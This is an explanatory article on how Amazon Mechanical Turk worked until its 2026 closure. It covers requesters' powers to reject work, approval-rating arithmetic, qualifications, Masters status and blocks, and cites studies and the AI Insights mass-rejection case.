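# Requester Power on Amazon Mechanical Turk: Rejections, Ratings, Qualifications and Blocks

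## How Mechanical Turk worked and what Amazon left to requesters

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was an online marketplace for small jobs that people could do at a computer but software did badly. Amazon opened it in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026. Amazon called the customers who posted jobs "requesters" and the people who did them "workers". Requesters ranged from single researchers to large companies. Workers chose jobs from a list on a website and often earned a few cents for each one.

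Mechanical Turk is named after a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen presented in 1769. Audiences saw a wooden figure in a turban and a cabinet full of gears. A human chess master sat inside, as Amazon explained in its *FAQs* for workers. Amazon first built its own version to label data for its online store, according to a 2007 New York Times report cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". A programmer could send it a question much as they would call a piece of software, and a person would answer.

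Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk on its homepage for labelling AI data, but also for surveys, content moderation, research, removing duplicate records and sorting products or images into categories. The food distributor US Foods had workers gather information from menus and websites to spot trends in what people ate. The Allen Institute for AI used workers to build datasets from which its models could learn common-sense knowledge. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports that in 2018 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, tried to reposition the marketplace as a source of annotation for AI training.

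In an October 2026 essay for In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, Krista Pawloski described her work on Mechanical Turk. Her first job there, in 2008, was tagging photographs with keywords. A picture of a cloud, for example, would also be tagged "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". Later she picked out brick kilns in satellite images, to help trace child labour, and one day she said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. Requesters could use pseudonyms, so she had to guess which company was paying her.

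Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. The Next Web pointed out that this figure came from Amazon's product documentation, not a recent count, and Amazon did not say how many workers were still active when it announced the closure. Some workers used the platform to supplement their income, while others lived on what they earned there. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) described joining in 2015, after an illness required her to work from home, and relying on the platform as a full-time job. She wrote that Amazon and its supporters had long said they never meant it to be a full-time job. A single refused payment was usually a matter of cents, but losing access to work could deprive a full-time worker of their living.

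### The life of a HIT

Amazon's unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, a self-contained job such as naming the colour of the car in a photograph. Requesters split large projects into many HITs. AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts* gives the example of a project to categorise 10,000 images, which becomes 10,000 HITs that hundreds of people can work on at once.

The requester wrote the instructions and set the terms. AWS's technical documentation page *HIT* gives the example of a HIT in which workers select the image that best fits a description.

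| Setting | Value in the sample | What the requester decided with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $0.25 | The payment for each approved answer |
| Maximum assignments | 5 | How many workers could each submit an answer |
| Lifetime | 86,400 seconds (24 hours) | How long workers could accept the HIT |
| Assignment duration | 300 seconds (5 minutes) | How long a worker had to finish after accepting |
| Auto-approval delay | 86,400 seconds (24 hours) | How long the requester had to reject an answer |
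| Qualification requirement | A score above 18 | Which workers could accept the HIT |

Suppose the requester posted this HIT at noon on a Monday. Most requesters first had to buy enough prepaid credit to cover the rewards and Amazon's fee. For this HIT, the rewards came to $1.25 for five answers. Amazon let some customers pay afterwards through their AWS bill. Once posted, the HIT appeared in the list for workers who met the condition.

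The HIT left the marketplace at noon on Tuesday, but a worker who accepted it at 11:58 had until 12:03 to submit. AWS explained in *HIT attributes* that workers who had accepted a HIT before it expired could still use the full time allowed. If a worker ran out of time, Amazon offered the HIT to somebody else. A worker who realized in time that they couldn't do the job could return it without affecting their rating.

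Say the worker submitted at 12:02 on Tuesday. The requester had until 12:02 on Wednesday to approve or reject the answer. If the requester approved it, Amazon moved 25 cents from the requester's balance to the worker's earnings. If the requester rejected it, the 25 cents stayed in the requester's balance. If the requester did nothing, Amazon approved the answer automatically when the 24 hours ran out, and the worker got paid. For prepaid tasks, Amazon already held the money while the worker was doing the task.

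The default favoured workers, because a requester who forgot about a HIT still paid for it. The requester chose how long the worker waited for this automatic payment, up to 30 days. AWS advised requesters to keep the delay as short as possible so that workers were paid quickly. A requester who set it to zero approved every answer on arrival and could not reject any.

A long delay also let unpaid work pile up. After each submission the website offered the worker another HIT of the same type, whether or not the requester had looked at the last one. A worker who spent the full five minutes on each could submit 96 of the sample HITs in an eight-hour day, worth $24, before the first 24-hour deadline passed. With a 30-day delay and 20 such days in the month, the total reaches 1,920 answers and $480, all of it still open to rejection. (This assumes a requester with that many HITs to offer, and a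 worker who stayed under Amazon's cap on HITs per day.)

Workers did not receive their money as soon as their work was approved. Amazon held a new worker's rewards until at least 10 days after the first submission. After that, workers chose to receive transfers every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days. Workers in the United States could take the money in a bank account or as an Amazon gift card. Most workers elsewhere could take only the gift card, but Amazon let some use a US bank account. Even on the shortest schedule, a worker whose requester let the full 30 days pass before approval waited more than a month for the reward. Requesters could add a bonus for good work at their discretion.

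### HITs and assignments

When a worker accepted a HIT, Amazon created an assignment, a record of that one worker's attempt at it. According to AWS's *Introduction to Amazon Mechanical Turk*, the assignment belonged exclusively to the worker and guaranteed that the worker could submit results and be "eligible for a reward" until the time ran out. It did not guarantee payment, since AWS told requesters in the same guide that they would pay only for satisfactory work.

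A HIT could have one assignment or many. The sample HIT allows five, each completed by a different worker. If the requester in the 10,000-image project wanted three opinions on every image, the project would have 10,000 HITs and 30,000 assignments. Requesters paid for repeated answers to check them against one another, or to collect a range of views when a question had no single right answer. AWS charged an additional fee on any HIT with 10 or more assignments.

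Requesters approved or rejected each assignment separately. On the sample HIT, four of the five workers could each earn 25 cents while the fifth, who had answered the same question, earned nothing. In everyday usage people often spoke of approving and rejecting "HITs", and Amazon did the same when writing to workers. The distinction matters because workers' ratings were calculated from assignments, not HITs.

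### A "venue" with no referee

Everyone who used the site accepted Amazon's *Participation Agreement*. In the undated version online in the platform's last months, Amazon described Mechanical Turk as a "venue" where requesters post tasks and workers perform them. Amazon stated that it was not a party to those transactions, that it had no control over the quality or legality of tasks or over requesters' ability to pay, and that it was "not responsible for resolving any disputes" between requesters and workers. It made an exception for tasks it posted itself as a requester.

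Amazon advised workers with a rejected assignment to write to the requester who had rejected it. To do so, a worker searched the site for one of that requester's HITs, opened it and filled in a contact form. Amazon passed the message to the requester along with the worker's name and email address. In its *FAQs*, Amazon warned that a reply might take a few days because some requesters did not check their messages daily.

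Workers could also report a requester to Amazon for breaking the agreement, which in principle included rejecting work without "good cause". But Amazon did not promise to decide whether such a report was right, or to pay the worker if it was.

The agreement provided for binding arbitration of disputes under the American Arbitration Association, with small claims court as an alternative. Amazon designed this procedure for claims between a user and Amazon. Users had to bring these claims individually rather than as class actions, and Amazon capped its liability at the fees it had earned from that user's tasks over the previous twelve months. On jobs worth cents, that cap would often have been very small. Users also agreed to indemnify Amazon against claims arising from their disputes with each other.

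Amazon took no part in judging the work, so "venue" was accurate in that respect, but it controlled much of the rest of the business. It decided who could open an account, held the prepaid money, limited how many HITs a worker could do in a day and could suspend anyone immediately, without notice and for any reason. It reserved the right to track workers' performance and rate them. When a requester rejected an assignment, Amazon's software withheld the payment and recorded the result. Under the agreement, Amazon made the decision itself in one case. If it terminated a requester's account, it treated all completed but unreviewed work as accepted and paid the workers. Amazon could therefore decide whether an assignment was accepted, but it chose to leave ordinary disputes to the requester.

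The agreement also classed workers as independent contractors, not employees of Amazon or the requester. By accepting it, workers agreed that they had no right to the paid holiday, sick leave or insurance that either might give its own staff, and no claim to workers' compensation if the work injured them. US minimum-wage law covers employees, so it did not protect workers who were correctly classed as contractors. A contractor who thinks a client has wrongly withheld payment can bring a claim under the contract, but few people will do so over 25 cents.

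This arrangement left each requester with four powers over workers:

- A requester could reject an assignment, and then owed nothing for it while keeping the work.
- Each rejection counted against the worker's approval rating, the percentage of the worker's submitted assignments that requesters had approved.
- A requester could attach up to ten qualifications to a HIT, such as a minimum rating, a location or the Masters status that Amazon granted to selected workers, and so decide who could accept it.
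- A requester could block a worker from all of that requester's HITs, and could record a reason that, as AWS noted in *CreateWorkerBlock*, the worker did not see.

### The closure in 2026

Amazon closed the marketplace in two steps. On 30 July 2026 it stopped accepting new customers. Existing customers could keep using the service, but The Decoder reported that Amazon would add no new features. On 25 August, news broke that Mechanical Turk would shut down on 30 September. Amazon had put a banner on the site, but Kauffman wrote that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw it and that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon emailed users two days after the news broke.

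Amazon gave no specific reason for shutting down Mechanical Turk. The banner referred only to "an assessment", and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) found neither a fuller explanation nor an official replacement. Pawloski, by then an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Amazon had been putting less into the platform for years while competitors such as Prolific and Scale AI drew workers away. Reporters also cited a 2023 study by Swiss researchers, which found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Requesters who wanted human answers had less reason to pay for work done that way. Both explanations are plausible, but Amazon has not confirmed either.

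Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) set 30 September as the last day for workers to submit work, but gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject submissions and pay bonuses. Amazon automatically approved any submissions still awaiting a decision after that. A rejection in October still meant the worker wasn't paid the reward, though it could no longer shut them out of future HITs because there were none. On 12 November, Amazon moved both the deadline for workers to check their payment details and the date for refunding requesters' unused balances from 30 October to 30 November. Transaction histories remain available until 28 January 2027.

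Long-standing workers also stood to lose an approval rating built up over years, the qualifications that requesters had given them and, for some, Masters status. Amazon's closure FAQs did not mention ratings or qualifications, and so offered no way to export them or have another platform confirm them. Under the Participation Agreement, users whose accounts Amazon terminated could not retrieve any account information, and all users could use information from the site only as needed to use the site. It is unclear whether Amazon would ever have objected under the latter restriction to a worker showing a new client a screenshot of a 99% rating; the clause's examples of misuse concern things like spam and harassment. A rival marketplace would have had only the worker's word for the rating and no obligation to count it.

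## Rejection and the approval rating

Only the requester who had posted a HIT could reject an assignment submitted for it. A worker whose assignment was rejected lost the reward, and the rejection counted against their approval rating unless it was reversed. The drop in rating usually hurt the worker more than the lost reward, because many requesters set a minimum rating for their HITs.

Requesters could reject work on Amazon's website or through its API, which let their own software control their HITs. In the 2014 version of the API, documented in Amazon's *RejectAssignment*, they could reject an assignment without explanation. Amazon required a feedback message of up to 1,024 characters in the 2017 version and retired the older version from June 2019. But a requester could satisfy the rule with almost any text. In its 2022 *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, the workers' group Turkopticon complained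 of requesters whose whole explanation was "Wrong Answer" or "Doesn't meet my requirements".

### What counted as good cause

In the Participation Agreement, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause". Workers accepted that a rejection for good cause cancelled any payment owed. Amazon did not define "good cause" in the agreement, and the phrase may not always have been there. *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) describes requesters as rejecting work "solely at their discretion". In *Taking a HIT* (2016), McInnis, Cosley and colleagues studied the agreement as it stood in November 2012 and also wrote that requesters could reject work for any reason.

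Amazon described a stricter standard for rejection to requesters than to workers. It told workers that requesters might reject answers they believed were wrong, or work that did not follow the instructions. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* recommended rejection only when workers were "clearly putting in no effort", and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for an honest mistake or for misreading unclear instructions.

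Suppose a worker looks carefully at a blurry photograph and labels a leopard as a tiger. The requester can reject the answer under the first standard but should pay for it under the second. The difference had little practical effect, because the second standard was only advice and, according to Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), the platform had no process for verifying that rejected work was bad.

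### Who owned rejected work

Under the agreement, ownership of the work passed to the requester "immediately upon your performance" of the task, regardless of approval or payment. A requester could therefore reject an answer, pay nothing and still use it without breaking the ownership clause. The worker could not reuse the answer elsewhere.

A requester who rejected work to save money and then used it would have broken the promise to reject only for good cause, since it is hard to justify rejecting work that is good enough to use. But requesters saw the work before deciding whether to pay for it. Workers could not see what happened to it afterwards, so it is hard to know how often requesters used work they had rejected. One worker told McInnis and colleagues about a requester who admitted not knowing what he was doing, left the rejection in place and "got free data".

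Honest requesters also lost time when they rejected work. If they threw the answers away, they had to post the HIT again and wait for new ones, as Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) pointed out in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*. Requesters were tempted to keep rejected answers only when the answers were good.

### Reversing a rejection

According to Amazon's *Approve previously rejected assignments*, a requester could approve an assignment after rejecting it if the worker had submitted it within the previous 30 days and the requester had not deleted the HIT. The requester then paid the reward and Amazon's fee, and Amazon updated the worker's record.

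The 30-day limit for reversing a rejection ran from submission, not from the rejection. Requesters could take up to 30 days to review work, so a worker whose assignment was rejected on day 29 had about a day to notice and persuade the requester to reverse it.

Amazon suggested that workers whose work was rejected write to the requester, and sometimes this worked. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) describes a task that confused some workers by calling a validation step "practice". The requesters let workers who contacted them complete the step and have the rejection reversed. This helped only the workers who wrote in, although the requesters thought their own wording was probably to blame. TurkerView, a review site outside Amazon's control, built a tool that put a worker's complaint into a case file and sent a link to the requester, who still made the decision.

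### How the approval rating worked

Amazon's developer page *QualificationRequirement* gives the approval rating, the percentage of submitted assignments that were approved, as a whole number. A rejection lowered the rating by the same amount whatever the reward, whether the task was a one-cent label or a five-dollar survey.

A worker who has submitted 1,000 assignments and had 990 approved has a rating of 99%. If the worker then does 50 quick one-cent tasks for a new requester, who rejects them all, the rating falls to 990 divided by 1,050, or 94.3%. The worker loses 50 cents in pay and can no longer take any HIT that requires a rating of 95%.

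To find out how many approvals the worker needs to recover, let *a* be the number approved, *n* the number submitted and *t* the target rating. After *x* more assignments, all approved, the rating is (a + x)/(n + x). Setting that equal to *t* and solving for *x* gives:

x = (t·n − a)/(1 − t)

Reaching a 95% rating would take (997.5 − 990)/0.05, or 150, more approvals. Reaching 99% would take (1,039.5 − 990)/0.01, or 4,950, because a 99% rating requires 99 approvals for every rejection, while a 95% rating requires only 19. At a minute per task, 4,950 approvals would take 82.5 hours.

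Even that assumes that nobody rejects any of the new work. Before the bad batch, requesters had rejected one in every hundred of this worker's assignments. If they carry on at that rate, the rating will creep towards 99% but never reach it. Hara and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), found that requesters had rejected 0.6% of the work in their sample. At that rate, our worker would need another 12,375 assignments to get back to 99%. (Amazon did not explain how it turned the percentage into a whole number. If it rounded 98.5% up to 99%, the recovery would be shorter.)

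Amazon showed new workers' approval rating as 100% until they had submitted 100 assignments, because a single rejection could otherwise take many points off a short record. After that, the early rejections counted. If requesters reject 10 of a newcomer's first 20 assignments and approve the next 80, the rating stays at 100% through the ninety-ninth assignment and falls to 90% at the hundredth. The newcomer then needs 100 more approvals to reach 95%, or 900 to reach 99%.

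Workers also did these calculations, with varying accuracy. One worker quoted by Turkopticon had lost 57 assignments to a single requester, which lowered their rating to 96%, and estimated that they needed 5,000 more tasks to reach 99%. If those were the worker's only rejections, the formula gives about 4,300, so the estimate was reasonable. A newcomer with eight rejections thought they needed 7,000 or 8,000 approvals to reach 99%. They actually needed 792, while reaching 99.9% would take nearly 8,000.

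### The AI Insights mass rejection

In summer 2022 a new requester called AI Insights posted a batch of HITs and approved the work, which gave it a requester approval rate of 99%. On 19 August it posted two more batches totalling more than 70,000 HITs, each of which took a click or two and paid one cent. Other work was scarce and the approval rate looked reassuring, so workers rushed in, and some did hundreds of HITs. AI Insights rejected all the work almost immediately. The fullest account is Turkopticon's *On the AI insights Issue*, from April 2023, written by organisers who were pressing Amazon to act. Amazon's side appears only in the replies they quoted.

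One worker told Turkopticon that the requester could keep the money, "only $1.31", if the rejections could be overturned. At a cent each, that is 131 rejections, and a worker with that many needs 12,969 approvals to have a 99% rating. Another worker had joined Mechanical Turk that day.

AI Insights' own approval rate fell to 5% the next day. Workers wrote to ask what had gone wrong and got no reply. Turkopticon reported that Amazon told some of them it didn't get involved in disputes between workers and requesters, and didn't answer others. The 30-day period for reversing the rejections ran out.

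According to Turkopticon, several Amazon representatives later said that AI Insights had made a coding error in its own task and rejected the work unfairly, and one asked whether Turkopticon knew what name AI Insights was now using.

More than 40 days after the rejections, a small group of workers found that theirs had been overturned. AI Insights' approval rate rose from 5% to 9%. If that rate covered all the work it had received, the change amounts to roughly 3,000 assignments. Turkopticon found no pattern in who had benefited, since some had complained and others had not. It also could not explain how anyone had reversed rejections after the 30-day limit.

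Turkopticon asked Amazon to reverse the remaining rejections. At a meeting in March 2023, an Amazon engineer agreed to look into a possible solution. A few weeks later, Amazon replied that it was "not able to make any retroactive changes". The earlier reversals suggest that somebody had been able to make such changes, though it is unclear whether that was Amazon or AI Insights.

Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* describes another mass rejection, which happened in mid-September of 2023 or a later year. The post is undated, but it appeared after the April 2023 article. One requester had rejected everything that a group of workers had done. The rejections were later reversed for some workers, the work disappeared from other workers' records, and nothing changed for the rest. Turkopticon did not know why.

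### How common unfair rejections were

McInnis and colleagues analysed comments from 391 US workers whom they had asked to discuss parts of the Participation Agreement. Of 1,092 comments, 437 (40%) dealt with rejection, but 303 of those came from the two discussion topics, out of eight, that were about rejection. The 40% figure therefore does not show how much workers worried about rejection unprompted, or how often requesters rejected work.

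In their comments, workers blamed unfair rejections on badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and dishonest requesters. In one case, pressing the enter key submitted the HIT before the worker had finished. Another worker lost payment for skipping a translation section that the survey didn't have. McInnis and colleagues accidentally introduced a bug into one of their own HITs, and 36 workers emailed them about it within minutes. In response, the researchers took the HIT down and replied to everyone.

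Faulty tasks were common enough to make these stories believable. Huynh, who wrote a survey with colleagues, registered as a worker in August 2021 and spent a week looking at language and speech tasks. Of the 56 she could open or preview, 14 had technical faults and 15 had problems with their instructions. Some of the technical faults appeared only in the preview, so those tasks may have worked for people who qualified for them.

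Requesters still paid for most work. They rejected 6,306 of the roughly one million HITs for which Hara and colleagues had a recorded decision. Workers spent 240 hours on rejected HITs and 33,130 hours on approved ones. But *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* warns that workers may have kept the rejection figure low by returning HITs they thought a requester might reject, which also went unpaid.

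The average also doesn't show how unevenly rejections were spread across requesters. Huynh and colleagues checked workers' reviews of 72 requesters and found rejections for only 10, but four of those had rejected more than 25% of the reviewed work. A worker could therefore go months without a rejection and then fall below a 99% approval rating in an afternoon.

### The requesters' case

Requesters had good reason to want some power to refuse payment, because some workers submitted junk. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The survey's minimum approval rating was deliberately low, which probably let in more spam than usual.

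Language models made the problem worse. The estimate that up to 46% of workers were using them comes from a small experiment in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers, from the Swiss university EPFL, paid workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They ran 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers through a classifier trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. It rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold of 98% probability.

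The sample was tiny, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. Summarising is also unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks, such as image labelling. Still, workers had agreed not to substitute automated methods for their own judgement, and ChatGPT's summaries were no use to a researcher who wanted to know how people summarise.

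Other requesters might have been happy with machine-written summaries. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a follow-up study on the rival platform Prolific that July. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they reported that the summaries they classed as machine-written kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did. They warned against treating all use of language models as cheating.

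According to *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on reputation systems for crowd work, requesters who accept all work are easily exploited because workers learn that they can submit poor answers without risk. Many workers accepted this reasoning. One told McInnis and colleagues that rejection was reasonable when somebody had not read the directions or had done work that was "not satisfactory at all".

That is a good argument for letting requesters reject work, but a much weaker one for letting them do so without review, because they often could not tell whether a worker had tried. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* describes early trials of a tool in which some screens came back with a jumble of objects, and the researchers could not work out whether the workers had been lazy or the tool had failed. In the EPFL experiment, six summaries counted as machine-written at one threshold but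 not at the other. A requester who used the looser threshold would have refused to pay six people on evidence that the researchers considered ambiguous. In the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 22.4% of workers said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too quickly. Some of them may have rushed, but finishing quickly doesn't prove that they did.

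When a task went wrong, requesters also had a financial reason to blame the workers, since they could then pay nothing instead of admitting their mistake and paying for useless data. Bad reviews discouraged this, but a requester could start again under another name, as AI Insights apparently did.

The best defence of Amazon's hands-off policy is cost, since paying somebody to examine a dispute over 25 cents would cost far more than 25 cents. But Amazon could still have reviewed mass rejections, where one decision would settle thousands of cases. It could have found them using the approval rate it already calculated for each requester. AI Insights' rate had dropped by 94 points in a day. Turkopticon pointed to another crowdsourcing platform that let workers ask it for help if a requester had ignored them for a week. Requesters who suspected fraud also had an alternative to rejecting work.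 According to Huynh and colleagues, Amazon suggested that requesters who were sure an account was a bot should pay it and report it.

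## Qualifications, Masters status and blocks

A minimum approval rating was one of many qualifications a requester could demand. Amazon's software enforced it, and nobody checked whether a worker's rejections had been fair. Qualifications came in four kinds.

| Kind | Examples | Where the worker's score or label came from | Extra fee for the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Approval rating, number of approved HITs, location | Amazon's records and the address the worker gave | None |
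| Masters | Masters status | Amazon's unpublished models | 5% of the reward |
| Premium | Left-handed, smoker, car owner | The worker's answers to profile questions | $0.05 to $1.00 per assignment |
| Custom | A score above 18 on a requester's test | The requester | None |

Every worker had a score on each system qualification. Since newcomers started with a displayed rating of 100%, Amazon advised requesters who wanted to exclude them to also require more than 100 approved HITs.

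Premium qualifications were mostly demographic labels. Workers could answer optional questions about their age, income, habits or possessions, and requesters paid Amazon for access to people who had given a particular answer. Amazon's price list charged five cents per assignment to select workers with a Facebook account, 50 cents to select by gender and a dollar to select for basic fluency in Spanish. In one of Amazon's worked examples, a requester pays 300 women $1 each and pays Amazon another $270, of which $150 is the charge for selecting women.

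Requesters could award custom qualifications on any criteria, by hand or through a test that Amazon's software marked against an answer key. Workers often took these tests without pay. Turkopticon's guidance for requesters, *Fair payment*, listed "uncompensated qualification tests" among the unpaid parts of the job.

*An Analysis of the Use of Qualifications on the Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Sodré and Brasileiro, 2017) found that 93.6% of jobs used some form of pre-selection. The few requesters who posted most of the jobs preferred custom qualifications. In experiments with three types of task, workers with a custom qualification generally gave more accurate answers than those without one.

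The share was much lower in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, where 49% of HITs required a qualification. But Hara and colleagues could record only HITs that their participants had accepted, which excluded work the participants weren't qualified to take.

### What an unqualified worker could see

Requesters also chose how strictly each qualification excluded workers. By default, workers who lacked it could find and preview the HIT but not accept it. A stricter setting also blocked previews, and the strictest hid the HIT from their search results.

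Amazon let requesters combine these settings on a single HIT. Suppose a requester applies the strictest setting to a US address, the middle one to a 99% approval rating and the default to passing a test. A worker in India never sees the HIT. A US worker with a 97% rating sees it listed but can't open it. A US worker with a 99% rating who hasn't passed the test can read the whole task but can't accept it.

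The default setting at least let workers see the HITs they couldn't accept. The strictest setting hid them, so a worker whose rating had just fallen might notice less work but couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to the rating. But hiding HITs also saved workers from searching through jobs they couldn't take, and it helped requesters follow Amazon's request to keep adult material away from workers who had not agreed to see it.

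### Masters

Amazon chose the Masters itself, using statistical models that compared all workers. It told workers that the models took into account the quality and variety of their work and how long they had been on the platform. Workers could not apply for the status. Amazon could withdraw it if a worker's performance declined or the worker broke the Participation Agreement, though the worker could later regain it.

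The 5% fee for Masters went to Amazon rather than to the workers, but Masters gained access to HITs that others could not take. Irani (2026) reports in *Algorithms of Suspicion* that Amazon made Masters the default when requesters set up a task. Requesters who kept the default excluded all other workers, perhaps without meaning to.

Workers could look up their own approval rating and number of approved HITs, but not their score in Amazon's models, the score they needed or which factor had kept them from qualifying. They could not apply for Masters status, so Amazon never had to explain a refusal. According to Irani, workers compared their statistics on forums and found that even excellent figures did not seem to predict who would become a Master.

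A patent that Amazon filed in 2011 gave Irani some clues about how the company might have chosen Masters. It describes ways to estimate a worker's error rate, such as inserting questions with known answers or comparing the worker's answers with other people's. It also treats speed as a possible sign of quality. The patent does not show that Amazon used speed to choose Masters, but if Amazon did, it would have marked down people who worked slowly because of a disability or because they were looking after someone at home.

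Amazon had a plausible reason to keep the formula secret, since workers could have gamed it. But it could have told individual workers that they needed, for example, a longer record or more variety without revealing the formula.

Requesters could not be sure that the Masters fee bought better work. *Master Turkers* (Trenge and Griffith, 2024) compared Masters with other workers on two established psychological scales and found that the Masters' answers were less reliable. This gives survey researchers a reason to doubt the label, but it is little evidence of how well Masters transcribed receipts or labelled images.

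### The price of 5,000 approvals

Workers with fewer approved HITs than a requester required had to complete other requesters' HITs to raise their count. Kummerfeld (2021) called this work "qualification labour" and tried to measure it in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*.

Amazon's website let requesters require a minimum number of approved HITs, with six options from 50 to 10,000. To find out which minimums requesters used, Kummerfeld collected published advice and examples. Four posts on Amazon's blog mentioned the requirement, three with a minimum of 5,000 and one with 10,000. Three recent papers used 1,000, while guides outside computer science suggested 100. A pinned post on a workers' forum advised newcomers to put approval milestones ahead of money for their first 1,000 HITs. Kummerfeld concluded that minimums of 5,000 or more were common, but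 had no count of the HITs that had them.

For the time it took to reach 5,000, Kummerfeld relied on four Reddit threads. Workers reported anything from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. At an assumed 20 hours a week, that is about 195 hours, or 140 seconds per HIT. (The paper's abstract calls this "full time effort", but 20 hours a week is half-time.)

Four threads are weak evidence, and people who post about a milestone may not be typical. One poster had passed 5,000 approvals and earned over $1,100 in their first month. The total is still believable, because workers in Hara and colleagues' data spent an average of 117 seconds on each HIT they submitted. At that pace, 5,000 HITs take 162 hours, not counting time spent searching for work or on HITs the worker abandoned.

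Kummerfeld's argument also depended on better pay beyond the threshold, for which the paper used Hara and colleagues' figures from 2014 to 2017:

| HITs that required | Share of HITs in the data | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| A number of approved HITs | 19% | $4.14 |
| Masters status | 1% | $4.03 |
| An approval rating | 38% | $2.30 |
| Any qualification | 49% | $2.63 |
| No qualification | 51% | $2.45 |
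| All HITs | 100% | $2.54 |

(A HIT could have several requirements, so the rows overlap.)

A worker who earned the overall median wage for 195 hours made about $495. At the median for HITs that required a number of approvals, the same hours would have paid $807. Even that higher wage was well below the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Some of the gap may reflect differences between workers rather than more generous requesters, because experienced workers probably finished faster and so earned more per hour from the same reward.

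A worker who lost a good rating lost access to many HITs, but not necessarily to the best-paid ones, because HITs that required an approval rating paid slightly less than average.

### Did the thresholds pick out better workers?

Kummerfeld tested this by sorting US workers into 15 groups, combining three bands of approval rating (97–98%, 98–99% and 99–100%) with five bands of experience. In one task, 216 workers read a 244-word document and marked each mention of two particular people or things. In the other, 224 workers rated how positive or negative ten pieces of text were. Kummerfeld paid 60 and 80 cents, aiming for $12 an hour.

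Workers passed the first task if their F-score, which penalises both missed mentions and wrong ones, was at least 80%. They passed the second if their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by less than 0.15 on average.

Workers with ratings below 99% did poorly whatever their experience. Fewer than a quarter of the workers in each of these groups passed the first task. More people passed the second task, but these groups again did worse.

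Experience had a less consistent effect. Among workers rated 99% or above, the more experienced groups did better on the first task. On the second, the least and most experienced groups did better than those in the middle. Even the pattern on the first task may partly reflect which workers stayed, since 657 workers opened the task and returned it unfinished, and more of them came from the groups that scored best.

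Each group had only 12 to 15 members, so one worker could move its result by seven or eight percentage points. Small differences between neighbouring groups therefore mean little. The drop below 99% is more convincing because it appeared in both tasks and across levels of experience.

In a follow-up on the first task, Kummerfeld required a 99% rating but only 1,000 approved HITs, and 60 of 92 workers (65%) passed. A requester could therefore get acceptable work from most workers without demanding 5,000 approvals, though about a third of these highly rated workers still failed.

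Kummerfeld recommended that requesters drop the experience requirement or test how low they could set it. They could also post a short paid task with few conditions and invite the workers who did well to do the rest. Another option was to ask screening questions at the start of a HIT, but workers who failed them would not be paid for that work.

These results give requesters good reason to use approval ratings. But the more requesters relied on them, the more an unfair rejection could harm a worker. A worker whose rating fell from 99% to 94% because one batch was unfairly rejected was no less skilled, yet would not have qualified for tasks that required 99%. Kummerfeld warned that the findings might encourage requesters to demand higher ratings, leaving workers more exposed to unfair rejections.

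### Blocks

AWS allowed each requester to block up to 100,000 workers. According to Amazon's *Block a Worker*, blocked workers could still submit assignments they had already accepted.

Workers blocked through the API did not see the requester's reason, which the 2014 version of the API required and the 2017 version made optional. Requesters who blocked a worker on Amazon's website had to type in a reason, and Amazon told them that the worker would receive it.

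According to an FAQ that a worker reposted in *Mechanical Turk Suspensions and General Speculation*, a forum thread with posts from 2019 and 2020, some blocks generated no email, so workers could not be certain how many requesters had blocked them.

A block directly affected only a worker's access to the blocking requester's tasks. *Block Worker(s)*, from the manual for the third-party software package pyMTurkR, said that blocking a worker did not affect the worker's statistics or ability to work for other requesters. This was true but incomplete, because Amazon also kept track of blocks. In early 2020, Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* said that the company investigated workers with frequent blocks or rejections and suspended those it decided were not using human intelligence to do their tasks.

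According to *blockWorker*, an older Amazon command-line manual, Amazon logged a requester's stated reason for a block for auditing purposes and could use it to decide whether to take "corrective action against the Worker". A worker might therefore have faced an investigation over an accusation they had never seen.

Amazon did not publish the number of blocks that triggered an investigation. The forum FAQ put the limit at four within six months, but its writer presented this as a consensus among workers that Amazon had not confirmed.

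One disagreement could also count against a worker more than once. Amazon's *Manage Workers* suggested that requesters might block workers whose assignments they had consistently rejected. A worker blocked this way had both the rejections and a block on record from the same requester.

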